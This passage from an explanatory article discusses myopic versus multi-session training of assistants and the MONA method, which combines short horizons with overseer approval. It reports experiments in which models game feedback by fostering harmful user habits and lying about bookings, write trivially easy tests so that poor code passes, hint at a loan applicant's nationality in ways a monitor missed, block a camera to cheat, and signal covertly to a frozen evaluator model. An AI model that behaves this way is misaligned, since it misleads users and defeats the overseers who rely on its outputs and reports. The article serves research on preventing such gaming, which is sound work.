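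Companies select assistants partly by users' reactions, as OpenAI did before releasing its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. But they compare far fewer candidates than Krueger and colleagues did, and usually less often, so the pressure towards assistants that change their users is probably weaker than in those toy environments. A company could check whether the winning version had changed its users by moving them to another version. If they returned more often only because the winner gave better answers, their higher return rate should fade after the switch, but some of it should remain if the winner had changed them.

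### From single replies to whole conversations

Standard training on ratings of single replies is myopic across turns, but one reply is enough to flatter or mislead someone. The three effects of the horizon suggest what would change if training covered many sessions:

| Behaviour | Reward from one reply | Reward over many sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery that users come to distrust | High | Low, once they stop using the assistant |
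| Flattery that users never tire of | High | High |
| Gradually making a user dependent | Little or none for later visits | High |
| Unwelcome advice that proves useful | Low | High, if users recognise the benefit |

A longer horizon would discourage flattery that users see through and encourage useful but unwelcome advice. It would also start to reward the assistant for making users dependent on it. Williams and colleagues point out that users can be short-sighted, approving of a reply whose harm appears much later. Training over many sessions would count this harm only if it lowered some later rating. For example, a gambler whose debts grow may never blame the assistant that encouraged the habit, and so may never rate it lower.

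Conversations in Williams and colleagues' experiments lasted only one or two turns, but models still learned to encourage harmful habits and lie about bookings. Training a model to ignore later turns therefore gives little protection against feedback gaming. The researchers also tried training over as many as ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm. But training was unstable, which they blamed on their optimisation method, so the result is too weak to show that longer horizons are harmless. They expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long conversations improve.

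In 2024, Carroll and colleagues wrote that training over several turns on users' live ratings was not known to be common practice. Researchers have since trained language models over several turns for other purposes. This training made a simulated seller less deceptive in Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment, but made a simulated prosecutor less honest in Wei and colleagues' experiment. Training over several turns can therefore change how a model influences a listener, for better or worse depending on the reward. Neither experiment rewarded a model for a user's later approval, so neither tests whether an assistant would learn to change a user's preferences to win that approval.

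### Combining a short horizon with an overseer's foresight

Myopia also removes much of what makes planning useful. A tutor trained on one reply at a time gets no credit for a difficult question that helps the student ten minutes later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a method whose name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, try to keep some of this benefit. An overseer, who may be a person or another model, judges how useful each action is likely to be for what follows. In situation s, training favours the action a that maximises

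r(s, a) + f(s, a),

where r is the immediate reward and f is the overseer's estimate of future usefulness. Rewards from later steps do not count.

An experienced teacher could score each of a tutoring assistant's replies by estimating how much it will help the student. The student's later ratings would not affect that score, so the assistant would gain nothing by making the student easier to please. It would still have an incentive to impress the teacher. Everitt and colleagues proposed a feed that earns reward for predicted clicks. Farquhar and colleagues describe this feed as a special case of MONA in which approval is the only reward.

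The MONA paper compares the method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, none of which was a conversation with users. In one, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, the model wrote correct but very easy tests, then poor code that passed them. With MONA, it earned less reward in training but did better on separate, more demanding tests.

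The second setting is closer to influence in dialogue because the model affected a later decision through the tone of its writing. It first rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. In the training data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality in ways a monitor missed, such as describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA did not learn to do this, and it scored about as well as possible without knowing nationality.

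In the third setting, a program is supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watches, but it can earn more by blocking the camera and pushing in two. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirmed from the original project's published data that a program trained in the ordinary way cheated 91.5% of the time, while one trained with MONA never did.

The protection depends on the overseer judging actions by how good they look in advance, without observing their results. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues calculated approval by having a frozen copy of a model finish the task and using the resulting score. The cheating returned when the trained model learned to signal nationality to the frozen model through the tone of its summary.

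This matters for assistants because an obvious way to estimate a reply's long-term value is to simulate the rest of the conversation and ask the simulated user for a rating. The simulated user would take the place of the frozen model, and the assistant could earn approval by influencing that user. Farquhar and colleagues raise a similar objection to Liang and colleagues' proposal to reduce sycophancy by showing raters the simulated consequences of a reply. Raters might then notice that flattery leads to bad results, but the assistant could also gain by steering those results.

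MONA cannot prevent flattery within a single reply, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. It also offers no guarantee over several turns. A system might find by chance a harmful strategy whose first step looks good, or pursue one because of a character it acquired elsewhere in training. The method can also miss good strategies that the overseer does not foresee. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA to train the systems of the time, because the possible harm was still limited and developers could rely on monitoring.

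A practical version would probably need a model to supply the approval, since people cannot judge every reply. Heath tried this in the camera setting with two simple classifiers, one predicting whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and the other whether it would lead to cheating. In the best run, the program never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% when approval was exact. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most configurations only once. A program that fails this often has little opportunity to cheat, so the lack of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

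Heath suggests applying MONA to recommenders, where slowly shifting users' preferences is the kind of multi-step strategy that a short planning horizon should discourage. The main difficulty would be building an approval signal that measures real value to the user instead of engagement. An assistant's overseer would face the same difficulty with every reply that might change someone, and would have to decide in advance whether the change was good.
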